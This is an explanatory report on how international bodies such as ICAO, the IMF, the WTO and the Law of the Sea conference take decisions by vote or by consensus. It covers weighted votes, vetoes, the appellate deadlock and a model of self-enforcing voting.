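The licensing change was due to take effect in July 2017 and to apply in practice from 9 November 2017. The tracking change was due to apply from 8 November 2018, which gave airlines and regulators more than a year to prepare. Changing the convention itself takes far longer. In October 2016 ICAO's members signed an amendment adding four seats to the Council, but it needed 128 ratifications. According to ICAO (2026), Ecuador supplied the last of these on 12 June 2026, almost ten years later.

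### Divided votes on seats and disputes

ICAO's members do outvote one another in Council elections. Russia lost its seat in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and tried to regain it in 2025. Ryan reports in *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* that Russia won 87 votes but needed 93. A Russian delegate asked for a new ballot, but the Assembly of all members refused. Russia's transport ministry complained that ICAO should act on "broad international consensus, not narrow political interests".

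Russia did not run when the Assembly filled the four new Council seats in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (UNN, 2026). The seats went to Ethiopia and Türkiye with 133 votes each, Oman with 125 and Indonesia with 110, according to *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (allAfrica, 2026).

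The Council also votes on legal disputes. Under Article 84 of the convention, it decides disagreements that members cannot settle by negotiation, and the states involved cannot vote. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a surface-to-air missile had destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had broken its obligation not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO described this as the first time the Council had ruled on the merits of a dispute between members.

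ICAO's announcement gave no vote count, and the UK Government's *MH17* (2025) said only that "a clear majority" of the Council's members had found a breach. As with the IAEA Board's finding against Iran, rewording the decision could hardly have won over the accused state's supporters.

However, the vote came more than three years after the complaint, and the Council issued its formal decision only on 30 June 2025. That decision was open to appeal, and Russia took it to the International Court of Justice on 18 September. AP (2025) reported that Russia contested the decision "on all grounds". According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia mainly argues that the convention does not apply during armed conflict, so the Council had no power to decide the case.

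If the decision stands and Russia is found in default, Article 88 obliges the Assembly to suspend Russia's voting power in ICAO. But under Article 86 an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the court has ruled, so the losing state could delay the effect of the vote by appealing.

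## How does the IMF decide when votes are weighted but seldom counted?

Under the Montreal Protocol and in ICAO, each state that votes has one vote. The IMF lends to countries short of foreign currency and reviews the economic policies of its 191 members. Its votes are weighted, so the United States has 831,394 and Tuvalu has 1,477. But the Fund's directors seldom vote. Instead, the chair listens to the discussion, works out which side would win a vote, and announces the conclusion.

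### Quotas, basic votes and the 25 directors

Every member has a quota, a sum that partly reflects the size of its economy. According to IMF (2026), the quota determines how much the member must pay in, guides how much it may borrow, and gives it votes in addition to its "basic votes", which are the same for every member. Leo Van Houtven (2002), the Fund's Secretary from 1977 to 1996, reports in *Governance of the IMF* that members get one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account, in their quotas. He also reports that basic votes made up more than 10 per cent of the total until the mid-1970s but barely 2 per cent by 2002, because quotas kept growing and basic votes did not. The Fund has since raised basic votes. Because each member has the same number of them, that number cannot exceed Tuvalu's total votes, so basic votes now make up at most 5.6 per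 cent of all votes.

The IMF's highest body is the Board of Governors, which has one governor for each member country, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank. The Board decides on quotas, new members and changes to the Fund's charter, often by postal or electronic ballot, so votes are counted on these questions. The governors leave most other business to an Executive Board of 25 directors, who work full-time in Washington.

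The appendices to the Fund's annual report, IMF (2025), list each director's votes. Seven countries have a director to themselves: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. The other countries share directors in groups called constituencies. Canada, for example, shares a director with Ireland and ten countries in and around the Caribbean. A director must cast all of a constituency's votes the same way, even if its members disagree. In November 2024 sub-Saharan Africa gained a third director but no extra votes. One of the three represents 17 countries and casts 1.4 per cent of the total vote, about a twelfth of the American director's share.

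The majority required depends on the question. Mountford (2008) explains in *The Formal Governance Structure of the International Monetary Fund* that most decisions, including every loan, need only a simple majority of the votes cast. Some financial questions, such as the interest rate that borrowers pay, need 70 per cent. Changes to quotas, new issues of SDRs (a reserve asset), and changes to the number of directors need 85 per cent. The political scientist Ngaire Woods notes in a 2005 paper for the G-24, a group of developing countries, that amendments to the charter need the same 85 per cent of the votes and also the consent of 60 per cent of the members.

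### Why the United States can block an 85 per cent decision

The two higher thresholds are shares of all the votes in the Fund, not just those cast. In April 2025 the members held 5,041,052 votes, so an 85 per cent majority needed 4,284,895. If every member except the United States voted yes, the total would be 4,209,658, which is 75,237 too few.

No other member can block such a decision alone. Japan, the next largest, has 6.1 per cent of the votes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have 14.1 per cent, but they would need more than 15 per cent to block one.

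The American veto can hold up a decision for years. In 1997 the governors adopted an amendment that would give every member an equal share of SDRs in relation to its quota. To take effect, it needed acceptance by 60 per cent of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes. By April 2002, according to Van Houtven, 107 of the 183 members, with 70.6 per cent of the votes, had accepted it, but the United States had not. American acceptance would have met the 85 per cent condition, although two more members would still have had to accept.

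A member's influence over the result can differ from its share of the votes. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, measured influence in the Board of Governors with the Banzhaf index. Calculating it involves going through every way the 191 members could divide into supporters and opponents, and counting how often each member could turn success into failure by changing sides. A member's index is its count divided by the total for all members.

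| Measure | United States | Japan | China | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.22% |
| Influence at a 50 per cent threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.05% |
| Influence at an 85 per cent threshold | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.91% | 2.59% |

On this measure, a simple majority gives the United States more influence than its share of the votes suggests. The last row puts the United States level with Japan, even though only the United States has a veto. This is because few alliances reach 85 per cent, and most of those only just reach it, so they would fall short without Japan or China as well as without the United States. The index treats every alliance as equally likely and gives no extra weight to a country's ability to block a decision alone. Petróczy calculates that influence would most closely match members' shares of the votes at a threshold of 58 or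 60 per cent.

### How the chair finds the "sense of the meeting"

The Fund has avoided formal votes from the start. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* (2017) traces the practice to 1946, when the Board gave its chair the task of identifying the "sense of the meeting". Under the Fund's Rule C-10, the chair must now ordinarily do this instead of taking a vote. The chair is the Managing Director, who heads the staff, or a deputy.

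The guide defines the sense of the meeting as a position whose supporters have enough votes "to carry the question if a vote were taken". This standard is looser than that of the UN or the WTO, where one formal objection prevents consensus. At the IMF, directors who object can stop a decision only if they have the votes to defeat it. Mountford reports that the Fund's Secretary keeps an informal count during the discussion. Any director may ask for a formal vote, but directors rarely do.

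After the discussion the chair delivers a "summing-up", which can itself have the force of a decision. It does not attribute views to particular directors. Instead it uses a set of words with agreed meanings:

| Wording | Number of directors |
|---|---|
| A few | 2 to 4 |
| Some | 5 to 6 |
| A number of | 6 to 9 |
| Many | 10 to 15 |
| Most | 15 or more |
| Directors, with no qualifier | All or almost all can accept the view, and it would easily win a vote |

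These words refer to numbers of people, but the decision depends on weighted votes. Under the guide, the chair should therefore also consider those votes, especially when a decision needs a special majority. In exceptional cases the chair may write "a majority of the Board" to indicate voting strength.

The two insiders disagree about how far the practice extends. Van Houtven writes that the Board ends its discussion of questions needing a 70 or 85 per cent majority with a straight vote for or against. Mountford, writing six years later, says the Board has settled most of these questions without a formal vote. Practice may have changed, or Van Houtven may have meant the Secretary's informal count.

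The Board also handles loans differently from general policy. Directors may meet several times to discuss a policy proposal while the staff redraft it. A loan reaches the Board only after the staff have negotiated it with the borrower and the Managing Director expects approval, so directors almost never reject one. Directors who dislike a loan can abstain, as several from western Europe did when the Board approved a loan to Mexico in February 1995. Abstaining put their doubts on record without counting against the loan, because a loan needs only half of the votes cast.

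The Fund sometimes relies on a weighted majority without a Board vote. In April 2026 its Managing Director welcomed Venezuela back and explained that "a majority of our membership by voting power" had established relations with the country, according to a briefing carried by The NewsMarket.

### An invented discussion

Suppose the staff propose that countries borrowing from the Fund must publish the terms of their other loans, and the proposal needs a simple majority to pass. The eight directors with the most votes speak in favour. They represent the United States, Japan, China and Germany, and the constituencies that include the Netherlands, Spain, Indonesia and Italy. The other 17 directors speak against.

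The eight supporters hold 2,638,335 of the 4,991,063 votes that directors can cast, or 52.9 per cent. They represent 45 countries, while the directors opposed represent 143. Under the Fund's definition, the sense of the meeting favours the proposal, and the chair may declare it adopted.

With the usual wording, the chair would report that "a number of" directors supported the proposal and "most" opposed it, but that it had passed. Because this would look strange, the chair would need the exceptional phrase about a majority of the Board.

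The chair would probably not settle the matter that day. Van Houtven writes that when a policy has only a narrow majority, the chair urges directors to keep talking until nearly all of them can accept the text. Directors often say which second or third choice they could accept. The staff might return with a proposal that exempted small loans or gave poor countries more time. But the 17 opponents would be negotiating with directors who knew they could win without the opponents' votes.

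With a 70 per cent threshold, the same proposal would fail. The supporters' share would also be slightly lower, at 52.3 per cent, because the total would then include Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, which took no part in the 2024 election of directors. A proposal can also fail when nearly every director supports it. If a decision needed 85 per cent and only the American director opposed it, the other 24 would hold 82.5 per cent of the votes, and the chair would have to conclude that it lacked the required support.

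### Does the practice protect weaker members?

In *Improving IMF Governance and Increasing the Influence of Developing Countries in IMF Decision-Making* (2005), Murilo Portugal, then an IMF director, argued that consensus gives developing countries a larger voice than their votes would, because directors have to persuade their colleagues. An able director from a small constituency can therefore change a policy. Consensus also makes weighted voting tolerable to borrowers, and governments are more likely to carry out decisions they helped to shape. Rich countries give up little, since they keep their voting majority on loans, the decisions that matter most to them as creditors.

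Woods is more critical. In *Good Governance in International Organizations* (1999), she argued that when a body decides by consensus, the real bargaining moves into private meetings, where nobody records each state's position and delegations with large staffs have an advantage. In *The challenge of good governance for the IMF and the World Bank* (2000), she called for changes to consensus decision-making in both institutions. Her earlier argument suggests that, at the IMF, the chair's judgement reproduces the weighted result but prevents outsiders from seeing which states supported it.

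Woods's evidence in her 1999 article came from the UN Security Council and the WTO's forerunner, and her criticism fits the IMF only in part. Portugal replied to critics who wanted formal votes, including Woods, that the Board's minutes record every director's arguments. That is a good answer to complaints about missing records but a weaker one to complaints about public scrutiny, because in 2002, according to Van Houtven, the public had to wait 20 years to read the minutes. The minutes also don't cover what governments settle before Board meetings. Portugal complained that the Group of Seven (G7), the main rich democracies, often arrived with fixed positions, and that the Fund's management consulted G7 directors before the others.

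An annex to *IMF Governance*, the Independent Evaluation Office's 2008 evaluation of the Board, found that the Board very rarely took a formal vote and that the summing-up reflected the views of the majority, as weighted by quota, along with those of the minority. It also noted that a fifth of the member countries could hold a majority of the votes. These findings support Woods's view of whose position prevails at the end of a meeting, but they do not show how far the discussion had already changed that position, which is Portugal's main point.

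The clearest victories for developing countries in Van Houtven's account suggest that the power to block a decision by vote matters a great deal. In 1994, led by India's finance minister, Manmohan Singh, they stopped a plan by the main industrial countries to give new SDRs only to recent members. In 2000 they defeated a G7 proposal on the interest rate for borrowers and drafted a replacement that the whole Board accepted. The first decision needed 85 per cent of the votes and the second 70 per cent, so developing countries had enough votes to block both. Two cases cannot show that small members never win on simple-majority questions, where a concession made in discussion may leave little trace. But they provide little evidence that consensus protects members who lack the votes to block a decision.

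Both writers proposed changes that would help in a case like the invented one. Portugal wanted the chair to postpone a policy decision once if a narrow majority of votes favoured it but most directors did not, which would have given the 17 directors more time to bargain. In her 2005 paper, Woods suggested that more decisions should need a majority of member countries as well as a majority of votes. The proposal would have failed under that rule because its supporters represented only 45 of the 191 members.

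## Why does the WTO not vote when its treaty allows it?

The WTO's treaty lets its members, of which there were 166 in 2025, vote on many questions when consensus fails, but they have hardly ever done so. In practice, one objection is usually enough to stop a proposal, unlike at the IMF. But the treaty rules out a vote in one of the WTO's two best-known deadlocks, over an agreement on investment, and it is doubtful whether it permits one in the other, over appeal judges.

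### What members may decide by vote

Under Article IX:1 of the WTO's founding treaty, the Marrakesh Agreement of 1994, members continue the practice of consensus that they followed under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). If they cannot reach consensus, they decide by a majority of the votes cast, with one vote per member, unless another provision sets a different rule. Vahini Naidu of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, goes through those provisions in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026).

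| Matter | What happens if a member objects |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions (Article IX:1) | A majority of the votes cast can decide |
| Binding interpretations of WTO agreements (IX:2) | Three-fourths of all members can adopt one |
| Waivers, which release a member from an obligation for a time (IX:3) | Three-fourths of all members can grant one, after up to 90 days of seeking consensus |
| Admission of a new member (XII) | Two-thirds of all members can approve it |
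| Changes to the consensus rule or the amendment rules (X:2) | The change fails unless every member accepts it |
| Adding an agreement among only some members (X:9) | The proposal fails |
| Most decisions of the Dispute Settlement Body | The proposal fails |
| Setting up dispute panels and adopting their rulings | The proposal passes unless members agree by consensus to reject it |

Three-fourths of 166 members is 125, so 42 members can block an interpretation or a waiver by voting no or staying away.

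Members first seek consensus for 90 days on whether to send an amendment to governments for acceptance. If they do not reach it, a two-thirds majority can send it. Most amendments that alter rights and obligations take effect once two-thirds of the members have accepted them, and bind only those that accept. Three-fourths of the members can then decide that any member still refusing may stay in the WTO only with the others' consent. This formal power is strong, but it does not extend to the consensus rule, because a single member could keep the veto by withholding its acceptance even if the other 165 voted to abolish it.

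Members cannot avoid this obstacle by reinterpreting the rule, because Article IX:2 forbids interpretations that would undermine the amendment procedure.

### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which handles trade disputes. It makes most decisions by consensus, and its rules don't provide for a vote if consensus fails. Under the GATT, rulings also required ordinary consensus, so a state that lost a case could block the ruling against it.

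When governments founded the WTO, they reversed the consensus rule for the most important steps in a dispute. The Dispute Settlement Body now sets up a panel of judges, adopts its ruling and authorises retaliation against a state that does not comply, unless the members agree by consensus not to. The state that brought the case can block that consensus by objecting, so approval is practically automatic.

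Reverse consensus applies only from the second request for a panel. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Brazil made its first request for a panel on extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States objected, and the request failed. If Brazil asks again, the United States will not be able to block the panel on its own.

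A state can still obstruct a case through decisions that need ordinary consensus, such as adopting a meeting's agenda. In 2021 the United States blocked the agenda of a meeting at which Venezuela was due to get a panel on American sanctions. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) describes this as denying Venezuela a right it had under the dispute rules.

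Appointing appeal judges also requires ordinary consensus, and an objection here can do far more damage. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so if the Appellate Body has no judges, the losing state can appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

### From the GATT to the vote on Ecuador

*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that the GATT of 1947 provided only for voting and did not contain the word "consensus". Its members came to decide by consensus anyway. The negotiators of the Marrakesh Agreement then wrote consensus into the treaty and kept voting for cases where members could not reach it.

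The WTO held a vote within months of its founding. On 31 July 1995 the General Council, in which all members meet between ministerial conferences, accepted a report on the terms for Ecuador's entry and put the terms to a postal ballot. *Ecuador's Accession for Ballot* (Raghavan, 1995) reports that Ecuador needed 70 votes, two-thirds of the 105 members, within 30 days. The decision to admit Ecuador is dated 16 August 1995.

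The Council had already agreed on the terms, so the ballot was a formality that the treaty required. The Council sent waiver requests from seven other countries, including Bangladesh, Israel and Jamaica, to a vote on the same day. Pakistan had made a similar request, but the European Union and the United States apparently wanted to give it no more than two to four months, and the request stayed in negotiation. So even when the WTO did vote, it seems to have voted only on requests that members had already settled.

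In November 1995 the General Council agreed to seek consensus on new members and waivers as well, and to vote only if that failed. Van den Bossche writes that members have voted very rarely since the WTO began. The Ecuador ballot shows that the voting procedure works, but it is a poor precedent for outvoting a determined opponent.

### The appeal judges

The Appellate Body stopped functioning around 2020, as Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records, because the United States would not agree to fill its vacancies. In April 2025 Colombia, speaking for 130 members, proposed for the 86th time that members begin choosing new judges, and the United States again blocked the proposal. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the Appellate Body, points out that the 130 included the European Union as one member, although it also spoke for its 27 member states. By his count, 157 of the 166 members supported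 the proposal.

By 24 November 2026 Colombia had introduced the proposal 102 times, most recently on behalf of 132 members. The United States says it has identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating rights and obligations that the WTO agreements do not contain. It also rejects the argument that the body should operate fully while members discuss how to reform it.

Some trade lawyers argue that the General Council could appoint the judges by vote. The dispute rules require members to fill vacancies "as they arise", a duty that Colombia's group also cites, but an objection in the Dispute Settlement Body prevents them from doing so. That body is the General Council meeting under another name, and when it meets as the General Council, it may decide by a majority of the votes cast. They conclude that the General Council can make the appointments that the Dispute Settlement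 Body has failed to make. The 157 supporters would win such a vote, since they exceed even the 125 votes needed for an interpretation or waiver.

The treaty's wording gives opponents a strong reply. It assigns the appointments specifically to the Dispute Settlement Body, and a footnote to Article IX:1 provides that the General Council, when it meets as that body, may decide only under the dispute rules, which require consensus. The footnote would achieve little if members could avoid it by closing that meeting and opening another as the General Council. Members also could not easily remove the doubt by adopting an interpretation with a three-fourths majority. Opponents would say the interpretation was really an amendment, and amendments to the dispute rules also need consensus.

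Van den Bossche also favours a vote, but his argument rests on the purpose of the decision. He distinguishes decisions that change members' rights and obligations from procedural ones that merely allow the WTO to function, such as adopting an agenda, choosing a chair or appointing judges. He argues that if a member abuses consensus to block a procedural decision, the others should consider voting. The United States, however, objects to how the judges used their power, so it is unlikely to see their appointment as procedural.

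Legal doubt only partly explains why members have not tried voting. Van den Bossche thinks they also value consensus because it gives small members an equal voice, at least in theory. He adds that states are unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against their vital interests, and the United States would be the state most likely to defy judges appointed over its objection.

The numbers support his view that members care about the practice itself. If 157 members wanted the appointments, at most nine did not. The African Group, one of the firmest defenders of consensus, has more than 40 WTO members. Most of them must therefore want the judges appointed but be unwilling to weaken the rule that prevents it, presumably because they expect to need the veto themselves one day.

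Members can also get a working appeal system without a vote by joining the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose participants send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The arrangement does not cover disputes with the United States, which has not joined.

### Agreements among some of the members

WTO members may negotiate a "plurilateral" agreement, which binds only those that join. To make it part of WTO law, those members must get it added to Annex 4 of the Marrakesh Agreement. Article X:9 allows this "exclusively by consensus", so no majority, however large, can put the matter to a vote.

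The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement has tested this rule more than any other agreement. It would make governments' investment rules more transparent and their procedures simpler, but it would not open markets to foreign companies or let investors sue governments. On 29 February 2024, at a ministerial conference in Abu Dhabi, 126 members, including 90 developing countries, asked to add it to Annex 4. India refused, and the request failed at six more meetings over the next year, with South Africa and Türkiye joining India's opposition.

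By the next ministerial conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026, 131 members supported the agreement, 94 of them developing countries. Karl Sauvant and Rajesh Aggarwal, who favour the agreement, write in St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation* that South Africa and Türkiye had withdrawn their objections. Only India blocked it. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that the country had shown "the courage to stand alone", according to Outlook India's *India Opposes China-Led IFD Pact’s Entry into WTO Framework*.

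Van den Bossche regards India's objection as an abuse because the agreement would neither impose duties on India nor otherwise harm it. India replies that the agreement would erode the WTO's founding principles and the limits of its role. It also points out that Article X:9 covers only "trade agreements", which leaves room to argue that an agreement on investment does not qualify. These objections concern the precedent, so showing that this agreement would not harm India does not answer them. India may also have motives other than principle. It has long resisted talks on new subjects until members deal with older demands from developing countries, and Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that it may have wanted leverage in other disputes.

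The General Council failed to agree on adding a separate agreement on electronic commerce to Annex 4 in February and December 2025, when 66 members backed it. The agreement's supporters instead went ahead with interim arrangements outside the annex, and by September 2026 it had 72 signatories. The WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, then accepted it for deposit. At a meeting in October the United States criticised her for this and the European Union defended her right to do it, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

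Proceeding without the objectors in this way requires neither a vote nor their consent. It suits rules that are useful even if some states stay out. But Naidu warns that the WTO's staff and committees may lack the authority to service an agreement that the full membership has not accepted.

### Responsible consensus and its critics

After the failure in Abu Dhabi, 46 members spoke in a General Council debate on consensus in May 2024. Nine of them, including Singapore, Norway, Costa Rica and The Gambia, had proposed that members commit to "responsible consensus". Under the proposal, members would weigh the WTO's interests along with their own, show flexibility, and negotiate based on facts and evidence.

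The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group objected that the treaty does not qualify consensus with words such as "responsible". They called consensus "non-negotiable" because, they said, it protects the smallest and poorest members from the power of the largest. The legal scholar Richard Steinberg, however, argues that powerful members dominate bargaining under consensus too. Samoa, speaking for the ACP Group, feared that a harmless-sounding phrase would lead to more fundamental changes. Türkiye complained that nobody had explained how the idea would work.

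China offered a more concrete version that July, before a retreat on decision-making that 122 members attended. A member that blocked consensus would have to give clear reasons and keep negotiating, and a mediator could help when an overwhelming majority favoured a proposal. The blocking member would keep its veto but find it more awkward to use. The United States had suggested in May that members start by showing more tolerance on procedural questions, such as the choice of chairs, but it continued to block the selection of judges.

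Naidu's survey of the proposals up to July 2026 shows that several governments wanted to go further:

| Proposal | How it would limit a single objection | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Members would agree not to block decisions that give them no duties and do not affect their interests | An understanding among members |
| Australia | On procedural questions, only sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned would count | A disputed interpretation, or an amendment that every member accepts |
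| Argentina | Plurilateral agreements with enough support could join Annex 4 unless an objector proved that a vital national interest was at stake | An amendment that every member accepts |
| United States | Plurilateral agreements could operate outside the WTO for a fixed period and then join if enough members backed them | None at first, then an amendment that every member accepts |

The members that rely most on the veto would therefore have to approve the most ambitious changes. India could refuse to accept Argentina's amendment just as it refused to admit the investment agreement.

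Australia also argued that members can vote when consensus fails without amending the treaty, because Article IX:1 already allows it. In its view, the veto rests on habit rather than law. The African and ACP groups reply that three-quarters of a century of constant practice has made consensus the operative rule. Australia has the better case on the text alone, since under the treaty members plainly "shall" vote on matters they cannot settle by consensus. But its argument covers only decisions under Article IX:1. It would not let members add the investment agreement to Annex 4 by vote, and a footnote would still prevent them from appointing judges by vote.

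The United States has proposed using another of the WTO's majority powers to interpret the security exceptions in WTO agreements, so that each member would judge for itself whether its security was at stake. According to Naidu, three-fourths of the members could adopt this interpretation. So a government can defend its veto on one subject while suggesting a majority decision on another.

The group of least developed countries also defends consensus, as does Paraguay in part. Congo wants the reform talks themselves to run by consensus, including the choice of their chair. Some of the objections are practical. Under a "silence procedure", for example, a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Naidu notes that a small delegation that could not keep up with the paperwork would consent by default.

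These groups are less united on plurilateral agreements than their joint statements suggest. Trade β Blog (2026) found that the ACP Group had nothing positive to say about such agreements, yet two-thirds of its members had joined the one on investment.

### The talks in late 2026

Katsuro Nagai, the Japanese ambassador who coordinates the talks on decision-making, reported in August 2026 that "no Member questions decision-making by consensus". He described the meetings as a discussion rather than a negotiation. Kanth's *WTO* (2026), an account for the Third World Network, which is critical of the reformers, lists greater use of the treaty's voting provisions among the ideas that members had raised.

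In September, India circulated a paper with principles for safeguards that might make plurilateral agreements acceptable, but it did not specify the safeguards. A few days earlier, the BRICS countries, which include India and China, had recognised at a summit the need for "appropriate pathways" to bring such agreements into the WTO. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether India was changing its position or only its tone.

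In October members discussed the proposals from India, China and the United Kingdom, but they were also still debating how to organise the talks (WTO, 2026). Trade β Blog (2026), in *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*, describes members as keeping the discussion alive until politics allowed real movement. On 30 November Okonjo-Iweala told members that no area of the WTO's trade negotiations had yet returned to substantive bargaining (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). Members hope to agree on some kind of reform at the next ministerial conference, due in 2028.

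## Do states avoid votes because the losers might defy them or leave?

No police force can make a sovereign state carry out a decision it voted against, and outside the EU few courts can fine it for refusing. A majority decision therefore depends on the losing states' willingness to carry it out. If the majority expects them to refuse, it gains little by outvoting them and may lose them as members. This may be one reason WTO members have not tried to outvote the United States over the appointment of appeal judges.

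Outvoted states may defect, which means refusing to carry out the decision or leaving the body. This explains why votes are rare only if outvoted states are likely to defect and majorities avoid votes because they expect it. There is good evidence that outvoted states sometimes defect, but less evidence that majorities avoid votes for that reason.

### A model of voting without enforcement

Maggi and Morelli (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. Earlier models of voting generally assumed that somebody enforces the result, and under that assumption some kind of majority rule is almost always best. The two economists asked which rule is best if nobody does. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, an earlier version, start from these assumptions:

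- The members face a series of yes-or-no proposals. Each proposal asks all of them to act, and it works only if all of them do.
- Acting costs some members less than they gain from it and costs others more. Each member knows only its own costs.
- The members choose a voting rule before they know what the proposals will be, so each is equally likely to be on the losing side.
- If any member refuses to carry out a decision, the others stop cooperating for good.

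Suppose each of ten states gains five units from a proposal it favours and loses ten from one it opposes. If seven states are in favour, they gain 35 units in total and the other three lose 30, so the group is better off acting. If only six are in favour, they gain 30 and the other four lose 40. With reliable enforcement, the best rule would therefore require seven votes out of ten.

Without enforcement, each outvoted state can save itself ten units by refusing to act. It has a reason to comply only if it would lose more from the end of cooperation. In simplified form, it complies if

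c ≤ dv / (1 − d)

Here c is what the state loses by complying now, v is the value it gets from a year's cooperation, and d is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. The right-hand side adds up the value of cooperation in all future years: dv for next year, d²v for the year after, and so on.

Let v be 2 and c be 10. If d is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, which is more than 10, so the state complies. If d is 0.5, future cooperation is worth only 0.5 × 2 / 0.5 = 2, and the state defects. The state complies when d is above about 0.83.

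The simplified condition treats v as fixed, but in the full model v depends on the voting rule, because the rule determines how often the group acts and how often a state has to act against its interests. The table shows this for the ten states, assuming one proposal a year and an 80 per cent chance that each state favours it, whatever the others think.

| Votes needed out of ten | Average yearly gain per state if all comply | Lowest d at which outvoted states comply |
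|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.18 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| 10 (unanimity) | 0.54 | No minimum, because nobody is outvoted |

Seven votes is the best rule if states care enough about the future to comply with it. If they don't, only unanimity works, though it gives them just a quarter of the gain. A compromise such as nine votes does not help. An outvoted state still saves ten units by defecting, and it has less to lose because the group acts less often. Maggi and Morelli prove that the best rule is always either unanimity or the rule that would be best with enforcement.

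### What makes a majority rule workable?

In the model, states are more likely to comply when the weight d is higher. It is higher if governments expect to stay in power and if the body makes decisions often, since the next benefit from cooperation then comes sooner. States with similar preferences are also more likely to comply, because they gain more from their organisation and so have more to lose by wrecking it, even though they may seem to have less need of majority voting.

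The best voting rule also depends on the stakes. If d is neither very high nor very low, it is best to use majority voting on technical questions and unanimity on sensitive ones, because states are more tempted to defect when complying would hurt them more. The EU divides its business roughly this way, keeping unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members.

Paying the losers can also make a majority rule workable, by reducing c. The fund that pays developing countries' extra costs under the ozone treaty probably has this effect. But states that favour a proposal may pretend to oppose it to get paid, and the winners may refuse to pay once they have what they want. If states care little enough about the future, unanimity is still the best rule.

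The model explains which voting rule states would choose, but it can be extended to explain why they leave an existing majority rule unused. Members that expect the losers to defect have no reason to call a vote, so they behave as if they needed unanimity. But the model does not fit the history of consensus well. It implies that a growing organisation may switch from unanimity to majority rule but never back, and Maggi and Morelli cite the EU and the International Standards Organization as examples of the switch to majority rule. Members of the UN General Assembly and the GATT moved in the opposite direction in practice, adopting consensus while the organisations' charters still provided for voting.

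Two of the assumptions are also doubtful. The first is that a defection would end all cooperation. That would hurt the states that had complied, so they would be tempted to forgive the defector, and a state that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. Maggi and Morelli suggest that expelling the defector would be a more believable threat, because the other states could keep cooperating. The second assumption is that all members are equal. Maggi and Morelli's intuition is that if some members would lose less than others from a breakdown, the best rule might give those members a veto, but they do not prove this.

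Frequent agreement also does not show that states fear the losers would defy a vote or leave. Treibich (2023) studied a related model in which the same members vote repeatedly. If they care enough about the future, every reform that passes can pass unanimously, even though the members never all want the same thing. A record of consensus could therefore come from members that value their relationship highly or from members that do not trust each other to accept defeat.

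### The Law of the Sea: winning the vote and rewriting the treaty

The UN conference on the law of the sea is the clearest case of a majority that needed the minority it could outvote. Developing countries agreed in 1974 to seek consensus because the few states able to mine the deep seabed refused to negotiate under majority rule. The compromise lasted for most of the conference, but not until the end.

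By 1981 the delegates had nearly finished a draft. It treated the minerals of the deep seabed as the common property of humanity and put them under an International Seabed Authority. The Authority was to have its own mining company, and private miners would have to share their technology with it. That year the new American administration under Ronald Reagan paused to review the text, and in January 1982 Reagan announced several objections. One was that a future conference could revise the mining rules, and once three-quarters of the parties had ratified the changes, they would bind the rest. The United States could therefore be bound by new treaty duties without its Senate's consent.

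Negotiators offered some concessions, but the United States was not satisfied and asked for a vote. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting no, mainly for reasons unrelated to mining. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and West Germany were among those that abstained. France and Japan, which also had mining interests, voted yes.

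The vote settled the wording, but each state still had to decide whether to join. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany did not sign. In 1984 they and five other industrial countries, including France and Japan, agreed to avoid overlapping claims to the seabed. In November 1993 a sixtieth state ratified the convention, so it would take effect a year later. Nearly all of the 60 were developing countries. The Authority was about to open without most of the countries that could pay for it or mine the seabed.

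By then, governments had been renegotiating the mining rules for several years in talks convened by the UN Secretary-General. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The agreement removed the duty to transfer technology and the limits on production, and it cancelled the procedure that would have let three-quarters of the parties impose new mining rules on the others. It also made consensus the general rule in the Authority. If consensus fails, the Authority's council can still decide most matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, but several groups of members can each block a decision if a majority of the group opposes it. One group consists of four of the largest investors in seabed mining, so three states can be enough to block a decision.

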